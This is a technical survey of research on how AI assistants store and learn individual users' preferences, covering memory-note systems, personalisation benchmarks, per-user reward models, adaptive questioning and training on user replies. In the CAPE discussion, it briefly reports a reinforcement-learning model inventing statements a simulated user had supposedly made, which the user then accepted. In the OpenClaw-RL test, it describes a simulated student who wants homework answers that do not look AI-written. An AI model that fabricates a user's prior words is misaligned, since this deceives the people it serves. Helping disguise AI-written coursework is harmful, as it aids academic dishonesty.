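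A new message can invalidate a stored preference without mentioning it. If Ines had written in June that the site job was finished, the reason for the eight o'clock rule would have gone, but a search for "message times" wouldn't find her remark. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for cases where new observations invalidate old memories in this way. *TransMem* (2026) stores each change as its own record beside the ordinary facts. For Ines, such a record could say that the time moved from ten to eight because of the site job. Giving the May note a scope of "while the site job lasts" would serve the same purpose.

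### Preferences that users never state

Ines stated her rule, but the preferences in the *PersonaMem-v2* benchmark (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) mostly appear as details in other tasks. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to polish an email that mentions what they eat. The benchmark has 1,000 simulated users, more than 20,000 preferences and 5,000 test questions. In the multiple-choice version, all four answers are reasonable but only one suits the user. GPT-5 generated and checked the data, and no real users took part.

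GPT-5-Chat chose the right answer 45.6% of the time with a history of 32,000 tokens. Padding the history to 128,000 tokens with unrelated coding and mathematics did not make results worse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is interpreting the clues rather than finding them.

Averaged over the OpenAI models tested, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a stereotype of the user's background and 33.0% for those that went against it, so the models were partly guessing from the user's apparent background. They scored 40.1% on stable preferences and 35.4% on changing ones, although the results for changing ones varied a lot. When they had to separate someone else's preferences from the user's own, they scored 17.5%. An assistant makes this error when it credits Ines with her brother's taste in music.

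The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to keep a memory of at most 2,048 tokens. It reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and rewrites the memory after each one:

*M*ᵢ = *f*(*C*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *C*ᵢ is the current chunk, *M*ᵢ₋₁ is the memory so far, and *f* is the language model, which has to choose what to keep before it sees the question. Training rewarded the model when the final memory led to a suitable answer. It scored 55.2%, slightly more than the 53.8% for the same model trained to read the full history. All 18,000 training questions were about simulated users other than the person whose memory it was writing. The training and test questions came from the same process, so some of the gain may not carry over to real conversations.

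Later results give another reason for caution about these scores. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, with no information about the user. It still got 44.6% right, far above the 25% expected from guessing and almost as high as GPT-5-Chat scored with the history. Evidently the answer options often reveal which one is personalised. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 26.6% under the same conditions, so the problem depends on the model.

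### A belief about a user who changes

HabitusMem, which Lu and colleagues presented in November 2026, is a system for writing notes that indicate how far an assistant should trust them. The name comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term *habitus*, for lasting dispositions that experience forms and can revise. Each note has four fields: a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. After Ines's message in May, two notes might read:

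- Accepts messages from 08:00 | evidence: message of 4 May | scope: work, during the site job | status: active
- Wants no messages before 10:00 | evidence: message of 12 March | scope: always | status: superseded

The idea behind the fields is that an assistant should hold a belief about what the user wants now, rather than a list of things the user once said. In symbols:

*b*ₜ(*z*ₜ) ∝ p(*o*ₜ | *z*ₜ) ∫ p(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁) *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*ₜ₋₁) d*z*ₜ₋₁

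The user's latent preferences at time *t* are *z*ₜ, the assistant's latest observation is *o*ₜ, and *b*ₜ gives a probability to each possible set of preferences. The formula is Bayes' rule with an extra step, the integral, which adjusts the previous belief for the chance that the preferences have changed since. It then multiplies the result by how likely the new observation would be under each possible set of preferences. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

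Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant is 95% sure Ines wants quiet until ten, and that each month there is a 10% chance she switches between wanting quiet and not minding. After a month without evidence, its confidence should fall to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Then she sends it a work request at 8:15. If the chance of that is 0.2 for someone who wants quiet and 0.6 for someone who doesn't mind, its confidence falls to (0.86 × 0.2) / (0.86 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.6) = 0.67. Another early request a month later lowers it to 0.37. Without the monthly adjustment for a possible change, the two requests would have lowered it only to 0.68, because the assistant would have kept treating the March instruction as if she had just given it.

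HabitusMem doesn't compute any of this. Lu and colleagues say exact inference over ordinary language is intractable, and they use the formula only as a guide to what a note should contain. The notes contain no probabilities, so the agent has to judge from the evidence field how strong a claim is. Status also covers something a probability can't express. For example, Ines may ask the assistant to stop bringing up heavy metal even though she still likes it.

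A language model with 9 billion parameters, called the writer here, reads the raw history and the current request, then writes only the notes that matter for that request. A separate agent uses these notes to answer or act. When the request or the history changes, the writer starts again from the raw history. An error in one set of notes therefore doesn't pass into the next, but each new request requires another reading. On PersonaMem-v2, the writer typically read 7,125 tokens, and 5,000 requests took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or 17 seconds each. The agent then received 515 tokens instead of 31,855.

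Lu and colleagues trained the writer on histories of 799 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2. It needs no training on the individual it serves. They tested it with two agents:

| What the agent received | PersonaMem-v2, Qwen | PersonaMem-v2, DeepSeek | VitaBench 2.0, Qwen | VitaBench 2.0, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% | 26.6% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Best other memory system | 48.9% | 43.8% | 31.4% | 31.7% |
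| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 32.9% | 35.7% |
| Full history | 56.9% | 52.7% | 33.8% | 31.2% |
| True preferences | not tested | not tested | 33.3% | 38.4% |

Both tests used simulated users. On VitaBench 2.0, a small Qwen model simulated the user and judged the results, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

HabitusMem beat the other memory systems throughout, but the full history was more accurate on multiple-choice questions. When the agents wrote their own answers to the same questions, HabitusMem scored 32.6% with Qwen and 38.2% with DeepSeek, compared with 22.7% and 30.2% for the full history. Answer options may help an agent recognise the relevant preference in a long history. Real users don't supply answer options, so the written answers are the more relevant result.

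One VitaBench case shows why exact details matter. A user asked for dog food without naming a brand, size or address. The notes contained all three. They also recorded that the dog's current flavour was chicken and that the user had already put a beef version in a shopping cart. Only beef was in stock, so the agent ordered it, and completed the purchase in all four attempts. Across all 771 tasks, Qwen succeeded in every attempt on 13.10% with HabitusMem and 12.97% with the full history, a difference of one task.

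The four fields contribute less than they should in theory. Lu and colleagues trained another writer to produce the same notes without evidence, scope or status. On PersonaMem-v2, these plain notes led to accuracy 1.3 points lower than the full notes with Qwen and 1.9 points lower with DeepSeek. On VitaBench 2.0, Qwen succeeded in all four attempts 17.3% of the time with the plain notes, more often than with the full notes. Training the writer to select notes for the current request helped most on PersonaMem-v2. When they hid the request from the writer, accuracy fell to about 40% with Qwen and 34% with DeepSeek.

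A smaller test shows where the status field fails. In ten constructed histories, a user withdrew a preference and later asked a related question. The writer marked the preference as retracted in all ten, but Qwen gave the right answer only once and DeepSeek twice. When the preference had been replaced instead, each model answered nine out of ten correctly. When a preference applied only in a partner's company, Qwen correctly ignored it in all ten questions about the user alone, but DeepSeek did so in only two.

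A retracted note can still help the assistant recognise answers that refer to the old preference, but the system then has to keep what the user asked it to forget. In one example, a user asked the assistant to forget a preference for modernist architecture over colonial styles. The assistant used the note to rule out three answers that alluded to the preference in different words, which it could not have recognised without the note.

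### How the user wants to be helped

PersonaMem-v2 and VitaBench 2.0 mostly test content preferences. MemPABench is the best test so far of memory for interaction preferences. Li and colleagues built it around their four simulated users and published it in October 2026. Each user works with an assistant for 99 sessions over four simulated months. The user only reacts to what the assistant does, for example by objecting to an unwanted reminder, and never names a setting. Five of the sessions are scripted events in which something goes wrong and the user changes one preference. Most preferences come up in three sessions, and those that change come up three times before the change and twice after it.

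The researchers combined four language models with four memory systems. Three systems retrieve notes or messages for each request. The fourth, file memory, has a model condense older conversation into a single file that the assistant always reads. The figures are averages over the four models:

| Memory | Correct setting | Correct both at work and in private | Correct both before and after a change |
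|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Retrieved messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Correct preference supplied | 99% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The middle column covers only the preferences that differed between work and private life. Four months of corrections made almost no difference to the retrieval systems. The size of file memory's advantage is uncertain because there were only four users, and the 95% interval runs from 3.9 to 15.6 points.

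Li and colleagues checked whether the models' prompts contained an applicable interaction preference when the models made their choices. They found one in 7 of 334 prompts from the retrieval systems and in 60 of 111 from file memory. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted, and all the systems had stored the objection. When a similar situation arose, retrieval returned the reminder or other events with similar content, and the assistant contacted the user again. Retrieval would probably miss Ines's ten o'clock rule too, since the emails it applies to are about roofs and drawings.

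File memory avoids this failure because it doesn't have to match a note to the request, but it loses information about where a preference applies. In a private session, one user asked to handle one task at a time. The file listed this under a general heading, and three of the four models then worked that way in a work session, where the user wanted everything organised together. Overall, models using file memory carried a preference from one setting into the other in 26.9% of the pairs where the preferences differed. They still failed on about three quarters of the preferences that changed.

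Retrieval may still work for interaction preferences despite these results. The three systems searched with the user's latest message, which seldom describes the kind of decision the assistant is about to make. A search for "how does Ines want me to contact her?" might have found the objection.

### Finding a preference and following it

An assistant can have a correct note in its prompt and still give an unsuitable answer. Chen and Paracha's PrefEval benchmark separates the problem of supplying the note from that of using it. In each test, a user states a preference, ten unrelated exchanges follow, and the user then makes a request to which the preference applies. The conversations are fixed in advance, with no live users. Leto combines retrieval with a standing profile, which it rewrites between conversations from the facts that are still current.

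Leto included the user's preference in the model's prompt in 84% of cases, compared with 12% to 69% for six other memory systems. The researchers counted a preference as present if at least 40% of its main words were in the prompt, which is only a rough test. When the preference was present, the model followed it 64% of the time with Leto and 32% to 56% of the time with the others. Overall, Leto scored 60.5% and the next best system scored 44.2%.

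When given the full history, GPT-4o mini followed the preference in only 3.3% of cases, even though it was always in the prompt. Newer models would probably do better, but the result shows that a model can have a preference in its prompt and still rarely follow it. The model is more likely to use the same sentence if it appears in a short profile.

MemPABench shows the same gap with newer models. When Li and colleagues supplied the correct preference, the models selected the right setting about 99% of the time. But for five settings, such as hiding the reasoning or asking for missing details one at a time, the replies matched the selected setting only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the rest. One model selected the setting to hide its reasoning, then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:". In VitaBench 2.0, Chen and colleagues also supplied the true preferences, and even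 the best model families scored only a little over 50%. Agents often chose a popular or highly rated item instead of the one that suited the user.

Better storage can't fix that kind of failure, but the user's reactions can at least show which notes help. Leto gives each note an initial usefulness score *u*₀ and updates it after use:

*u* = (*k* × *u*₀ + number of good outcomes) / (*k* + number of outcomes)

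The value of *k* sets how much weight the initial guess carries. If a note starts at 0.5 with *k* = 4 and the user corrects the assistant after each of its first three uses, the score falls to 2/7, or 0.29. If a note's score falls below a set threshold, Leto keeps the note but stops retrieving it. Chen and Paracha point out that feedback on an answer affects the score of every note used to produce it, so a good note can lose points because of a bad one. A note that the assistant never uses gets no feedback, so an initial score that is too low is never corrected.

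## Reward models for individual users and questions for new ones

A written note can record that Ines likes short, informal replies, but not which quality she would give up if she couldn't have both. A reward model gives each candidate reply a single score, so its scores have to reflect such trade-offs. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a reward model typically takes thousands of comparisons, which is too much data to collect from each user. Researchers therefore train most of the model on many people's choices and learn only a short list of numbers for each user.

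### A user as a list of weights

The shared part of the model, written φ, turns a response into a list of feature scores, such as how brief and how formal it is. Each user has a list of weights *w*, one per feature, and a negative weight means that the user dislikes the feature. The user's score for a response is

score = *w*·φ(response) = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

Putting two such scores into the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the user picks response A over response B:

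P(A over B) = σ(*w*·φ(A) − *w*·φ(B)) = σ(*w*·*d*), where *d* = φ(A) − φ(B)

Suppose the features are brevity and formality, and Ines's weights start at (0, 0). The assistant shows her two replies to a client, and she picks the short informal one over the long formal one. The feature difference *d* is (1, −1), and the model had given her choice a probability of σ(0) = 0.50. Learning moves the weights in the direction that makes the observed choice more probable:

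new *w* = *w* + step size × (1 − P) × *d*

With a step size of 1, the new weights are (0, 0) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5). The score difference is now 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1, so the predicted chance of the same choice rises to σ(1) = 0.73. A second identical choice would move each weight by only 1 − 0.73 = 0.27.

The first choice doesn't show whether Ines cares about length, tone or both, so the update gives both equal credit. If she next chooses between a short formal reply and a long informal one, *d* is (1, 1), the two weights cancel, and the prediction returns to 0.50. Her answer would reveal much more than another choice like the first.

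### Where the shared features come from

Three methods from 2025 use this scoring rule: PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues), LoRe (Bose, Xiong and colleagues) and the reward-feature models in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues). Developers don't have to name the features, because each method learns them, along with each person's weights, from comparisons labelled with who made them. For a new user, each method keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights.

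PReF starts from a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and a 1 or 0 for each choice. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds a few patterns that account for most of the table. Training starts from these patterns and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Without that starting point, results varied widely between runs. The method needs many people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets offer, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models supply most of the judgements.

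LoRe takes an existing reward model, which represents each response as 4,096 numbers, and learns to condense those numbers into a few features. A user's weights on these features must be zero or more and add up to 1. That rules out Ines's weights of (0.5, −0.5), so LoRe would need a separate "informality" feature to represent her taste.

Reward-feature models learn the features inside a language model. Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the data requirement depends on the number of raters *m* and the number of comparisons *n* from each. For large *m*, their bound on the gap between a model's error in training and its error on the whole population is proportional to

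√((*W*/*n* + *B*) / *m*)

where *W* is how much the error varies within one rater's choices and *B* is how much it varies between raters. More comparisons per rater shrink only *W*/*n*, so with a fixed set of raters some error always remains. For a fixed total of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person.

The published results are hard to compare because the tests differ:

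| Method | Comparisons from a new user | Simulated preferences | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 5 to 15 | Preferred to the standard answer 76.7% of the time after 5 comparisons, 80.2% after 10 | Preferred to GPT-4o's standard answer 67% of the time after 15 |
| LoRe, as published | 9 simulated, about 4 or 50 real | 93% to 96% of choices predicted | 66% to 71% of choices predicted |
| Reward-feature models | 10 to 50 | About 70% of choices predicted after 10 | Not tested directly |

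PReF has the most direct test with people. Its 28 volunteers each made 30 comparisons, without knowing that the first 15 set their weights and the last 15 tested the result. But the test compared the tuned answers only with GPT-4o's default answers, not with answers tuned to another volunteer's weights or to the group's average, so some of the 67% win rate may reflect qualities that nearly everyone likes.

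In the experiment that came closest to testing real users, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of people. Each model had learned from a group's pooled judgements, which probably averaged out individual differences. In a control experiment with simulated users, personalising only the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than leaving the model unchanged. This suggests that the features have to be learned from data that keeps each person's judgements separate.

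### How much the personal weights add

LoRe's published accuracy figures are too high. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRe's released code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Correcting this reduced accuracy in their replication from about 98% to about 59%, which is no better than the general reward model that LoRe builds on. Correspondence with LoRe's developers pointed to the same cause.

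In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) also re-ran the earlier methods and added one that tracks its uncertainty about a user. Each of the user's comparisons produces an estimate of their tastes and a variance, which is larger for less reliable estimates. The method averages the estimates, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. With invented numbers, an estimate of 1 with variance 1 and an estimate of 0 with variance 4 combine to 0.8 with variance 0.8. The combined estimate and its uncertainty then determine the user's weights.

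The method also makes more cautious predictions when the features disagree about a pair:

P(A over B) = σ(*w*·*d* / √(1 + π*s*²/8))

*s*² measures how much the features disagree, given the user's weights. A score difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 if *s*² is 0 and 0.65 if *s*² is 4.

The table below shows the share of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly. One column uses simulated users, created by mixing the scores of ten reward models. The other two use real people's choices, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between AI responses in PRISM, a dataset whose participants Kirk and colleagues later recruited again.

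| Method | Simulated users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

PReF scored 94.4% on simulated users whose choices it had trained on, but only 81.1% on new ones. With real people, even the best method gained just one or two points over a single model for everyone. Tracking uncertainty had a clearer benefit for the predicted probabilities. On PRISM, the average gap between them and actual choices fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points, and accurate probabilities let an assistant tell when it should ask the user a question.

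Eldagla and colleagues measured the personal contribution directly by splitting each user's weights in two:

*w* = *w̄* + δ

The first part, *w̄*, is the same for everybody, and δ is how one user differs from it. In a dataset of 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the personal part by setting every δ to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For 60 further people, the shared part alone correctly predicted 66.6% of choices. Fitting a δ for each of them did not help, as accuracy was 65.4% after 5 comparisons and 66.1% after 50.

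The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. Among simulated users with conflicting preferences, a user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's. When the researchers added an artificial taste to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per person. The method could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the underlying reward model doesn't represent.

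How much a person's own data helps also depends on the subject. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, politics and immigration. Predictions based on a person's own earlier answers were 8.7 points more accurate than predictions based on someone else's. So people differ predictably in their values, even if their choices between chatbot responses mostly follow shared standards of quality. None of these datasets covers how people like their own emails written.

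Personal weights are also harder to inspect than notes. A developer could replace brevity and formality with their sum and difference, adjust everyone's weights to match, and get exactly the same predictions, so a learned feature needn't correspond to any quality Ines could name. Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret the shared direction by comparing it with concepts such as confidence and fluency, which they defined through contrasting example texts. It aligned weakly with several, but the results depended on which language model had written the examples. For "repetition", examples from two models produced directions that partly opposed each other.

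### Choosing what to ask a new user

The results on δ favour using the average user's weights during the cold start and moving away from them only as evidence about the new user accumulates. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which learns individual tastes in generated images, splits the weights in the same way because this can make estimates less erratic when a user has supplied only a few comparisons.

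A system can also choose its questions so that each answer tells it more. PReF gives every possible comparison an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = √(*d*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*d*), where *H* = Σ P(1 − P)*d*ₛ*d*ₛᵀ + β*I*

The sum runs over the comparisons the user has already made, with feature differences *d*ₛ, so it depends on which combinations of features the system has tested. β is a small constant. After Ines's first choice, with β = 0.1, another pair like the first has an uncertainty of 2.0. A pair with a short formal reply and a long informal one has an uncertainty of 4.5, so PReF would generate such a pair and show it to her next. With simulated judgements, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

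An assistant can also ask questions that don't involve comparisons. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write its own questions, an approach they called GATE. The model could invent an article and ask whether the user would read it, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask something open, such as what hobbies they enjoy and why. The answers can resolve ambiguities that examples leave open, such as whether someone who reads articles about tennis follows the professional tour or wants a better serve.

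In a test of GATE, 388 participants spent five minutes each on one of three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or specifying which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases. The answers it had elicited were often more informative than instructions participants wrote themselves, and participants reported that answering took less effort. But GPT-4 chose its questions by following a prompt to be informative, without calculating how useful any answer would be.

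CAPE does calculate it. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, first learn from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For a new user, CAPE keeps a probability for each possible kind of person, *z*, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer. One version picks the question with the largest information gain:

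gain = *H*(*z*) − average *H*(*z* after the answer)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of all users are casual and half are formal, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about a new user's type. If 90% of casual users and 10% of formal ones like a conversational tone, either answer to a question about tone makes one type 90% likely. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If half of each group likes worked examples, a question about examples provides no information about the type, even though its answer is just as hard to predict as the one about tone.

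In one example, two simulated users ask why someone might walk to work. CAPE asks each user how much they want a conversational tone, on a scale from 1 to 5. One answers 5, so CAPE asks about humour next, while the other answers 1 and is asked about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE has found all three of each user's preferences. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions asks both users the same five questions and finds one of their six preferences.

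The main test covered medical, mathematical, social and everyday reasoning problems. Each problem had about 15 possible preferences, of which a simulated user cared about two to four. On the scale below, 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with the user's full profile:

| Method | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| Average user's preferences | 0 | 75.5 |
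| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |

Most of the gain over a generic answer came from knowing what people usually want. Choosing questions adaptively mattered less than knowing which preferences tend to go together, since CAPE did as well with five chosen questions as with six random ones. The simulated users answered briefly and consistently, which real people may not do. A more cooperative simulated user led the reinforcement-learning model to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them.

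### When another question isn't worth it

Asking five questions raised CAPE's score by about five points over asking none. Answering five questions may be worthwhile for a preference that Ines will hold for years, but probably not for one email. Fifteen of PReF's comparisons would require her to read 30 responses before the assistant had done any work.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. The system should minimize

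α × effort + β × error

where effort could be the number of words that the user types and error is how often the system's decisions differ from the user's. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) sets up the problem similarly. An assistant asks about *k* of the *n* features of a task and guesses the rest, and the user's benefit depends on how close the output comes and how many questions they had to answer. On either account, a question is worth asking only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of answering. A wrong guess in an email to an important client makes a question easier to justify than a wrong guess in a private summary.

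Asking too many questions can also lower the quality of the answers. Xu, Adams and colleagues cite research showing that people take less care as a survey goes on. Their system stops when the best remaining question would be much less informative than the first. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the benefit of using all of a person's recorded answers. A standard adaptive test kept at most 42%. The answers came from real people who had already completed the survey, so these results don't show how people would react to an assistant's questions.

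Asking badly chosen questions can be worse than asking none. Bose, Li and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences led to an answer that fit those preferences worse than a generic one.

### What a list of weights leaves out

If the shared features don't include something Ines cares about, no weight can represent it. Suppose she rejects a draft because of its bullet points, and the only features are brevity and formality. The update will attribute her choice to whichever of the two also differed between the drafts. PReF's test with volunteers had this limit, because its features came from simulated users who differed on only seven attributes, such as length. Adding features helps, but each one adds a weight to estimate from the same few choices. With 40 comparisons per user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little benefit beyond six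 features.

A single list of weights also ignores when each preference applies. Ines chooses short answers on her phone and long ones about contracts, and these choices may cancel out, leaving a brevity weight near zero. The features can depend on the request as well as the response, so a model could in principle learn "brief answer to a contract question" as a feature, but only if enough people in its training data make that distinction. Lee and colleagues leave adapting to context, and to tastes that change over time, for future work. CAPE avoids the problem by starting again with each task, but it has to ask more questions.

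A practical obstacle is that ordinary use produces few clear comparisons between responses. An assistant usually shows one answer, and the user seldom evaluates it in the next message. Research data can have the same shortage. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could include a comparison with PReF and LoRe for only one of its dataset families, because the others recorded what users had written but not which responses they preferred.

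An edited draft does supply a pair, but its two versions often differ in several ways. When Ines deletes a greeting, shortens an apology and corrects a date, the model receives one value of *d* that mixes all three changes. An assistant could occasionally offer her two drafts that differ in only one way, or [use methods that learn from conversations without comparisons](#).

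## Training and steering the model on a user's conversations

A complaint such as "too long, and drop the bullet points" doesn't give a reward model a pair of answers to compare, but a language model that has read it will usually write a better summary. Several recent methods measure how the model's behaviour changes after it reads the user's reply, then apply that change in later conversations.

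### Scoring the same answer twice

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself. After each reply from the user, the program does the following:

1. It takes the answer the model gave and notes how probable the model considered each token while writing it.
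2. It adds the user's reply to the original request, telling the model to treat it as a future message that should guide the answer. It then computes the probability of the same tokens again.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make tokens more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The signal for each token is

signal = log π(token | context, reply) − log π(token | context)

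where π is the probability the model gives to the token, and the context is the conversation so far plus the part of the answer already written.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.30 at first and 0.03 with the objection in the model's context. The signal is log 0.03 − log 0.30 = −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to continue after "YES". If the probability of "YES" itself rose from 0.60 to 0.66, its signal would be about +0.1. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

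The model doesn't have to write a new answer, so processing each reply takes little compute. Irrelevant replies also do little harm. When a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks "What is 27\*4?", the signals for the email are close to zero. When the user asks for a more formal version instead, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative signals. The model then writes later work emails more formally, even if the user wanted formality only for this one.

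Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealized assumptions, the average signal equals the answer's latent value to the user minus a normalizing term. One assumption is that the model uses the reply as evidence, as in Bayes' rule. Taken literally, this would favor answers that draw complaints. For example, a user is more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a long answer than after a short one, so Bayes' rule would make the long answer more probable. The method seems to work because the prompt presents the reply as guidance. The experiments support the method better than the derivation does.

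### From real conversations to simulated tastes

The main experiment used 14,000 conversations between real people and chatbots, which contained about 50,000 replies. They came from WildFeedback, a selection of the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations that show signs such as dissatisfaction or a request for revision. The table shows scores before and after training for two of the four models:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
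|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The smaller model's score in maths and coding was the only one to fall by more than 0.1 points. The other two models, from the Olmo family, gained at most 1.8 points on any test. After training on 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but lost 0.6 points in maths and coding.

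Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether the models had simply copied the answers in these conversations, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. When they trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers and ignore the replies, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9.

This experiment produced one model for everybody. A separate experiment tested personalisation with simulated users. One user preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and commented on each answer accordingly. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. In another run, a larger model learned three compatible preferences one after another, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones.

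These figures make learning look faster than it would be for Ines. Every reply from the simulated user concerned its preferences, but Peng and colleagues found that only about 18% of real follow-ups contained a judgement. At that rate, 50 useful replies would take about 280 follow-ups. The same language model also played the user and judged the summaries, with instructions to ignore factual correctness.

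### Votes and hints

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model behind OpenClaw, an assistant that works on a person's own computer, while the person is using it. The system extracts two signals from each reply.

A second model, the judge, reads the assistant's action and what came next. It votes several times on whether the action went well (+1), badly (−1) or neither (0), and the majority becomes the reward for the whole answer. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" earns a positive vote and nothing more. From "you should have checked the file first", the judge writes a short hint, and the system rescores the old answer with the hint in the prompt, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the raw reply. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses:

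loss = *w*₁ × loss from the vote + *w*₂ × loss from the hint

Both weights default to 1. Votes are available for nearly every turn but contain little information. Hints are rarer, but they show which words to change.

A bad hint can push the model towards words it would never normally use and make training unstable. The judge therefore writes several hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's most likely next words the least. The system also limits each token's signal, in these tests to between −1 and +1, so the −2.3 in the earlier example would count as −1.

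The test had three simulated users: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. None of them stated these preferences in the first message of a session. A method succeeded once its first response suited the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions that took:

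| Method | Three users share one model | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (written memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (written memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The headline figure of 10.3 sessions applies only when the three users train one model together. For an assistant that learns from one person, training was no faster than keeping notes, though it avoids adding notes to every prompt.

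Sharing one model worked here partly because the users did different jobs, so the task indicated whose preferences applied. Two architects who both write to clients, one warmly and one curtly, would train a shared model toward opposite styles. The preferences were also unusually easy to detect. For example, grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long.

### One model that reads a description of each user

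Another way to share one model among users is to train it on many people's conversations and give it a description of whoever is using it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls its version reinforcement learning from human interaction. A language model first summarizes each person's past conversations in a short description, such as "likes answers with numbers and evidence". Two methods then produce training pairs without asking the user to rank anything.

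The first method, user-guided rewrites, applies when a user has asked for an improvement. The model revises its answer, and the revision is treated as better than the original. The second, user-based rewards, covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using the user's description, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. Both methods then use direct preference optimization, as C3PO did for single corrections, with the description included in the prompt.

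Jin and colleagues tested the results on later conversations of 100 real WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each user would prefer the new answer to the one ChatGPT had originally given. Every model in this comparison had a description of the user:

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 47.3% |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.9% |
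| Rewards that ignore the user's description | 48.4% |
| User-based rewards | 52.5% |

About two thirds of the gain from rewrites came without the users' feedback. The feedback added another 7.6 points, and the description added 4.1 in the second method. In PRISM-X, too, most of the benefit came from training that suits people in general.

Ten people also compared the two methods' answers with the untrained model's, and preferred the methods' answers 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They were judging on behalf of other users, so this is good evidence that the answers were better but weaker evidence that they suited each user personally.

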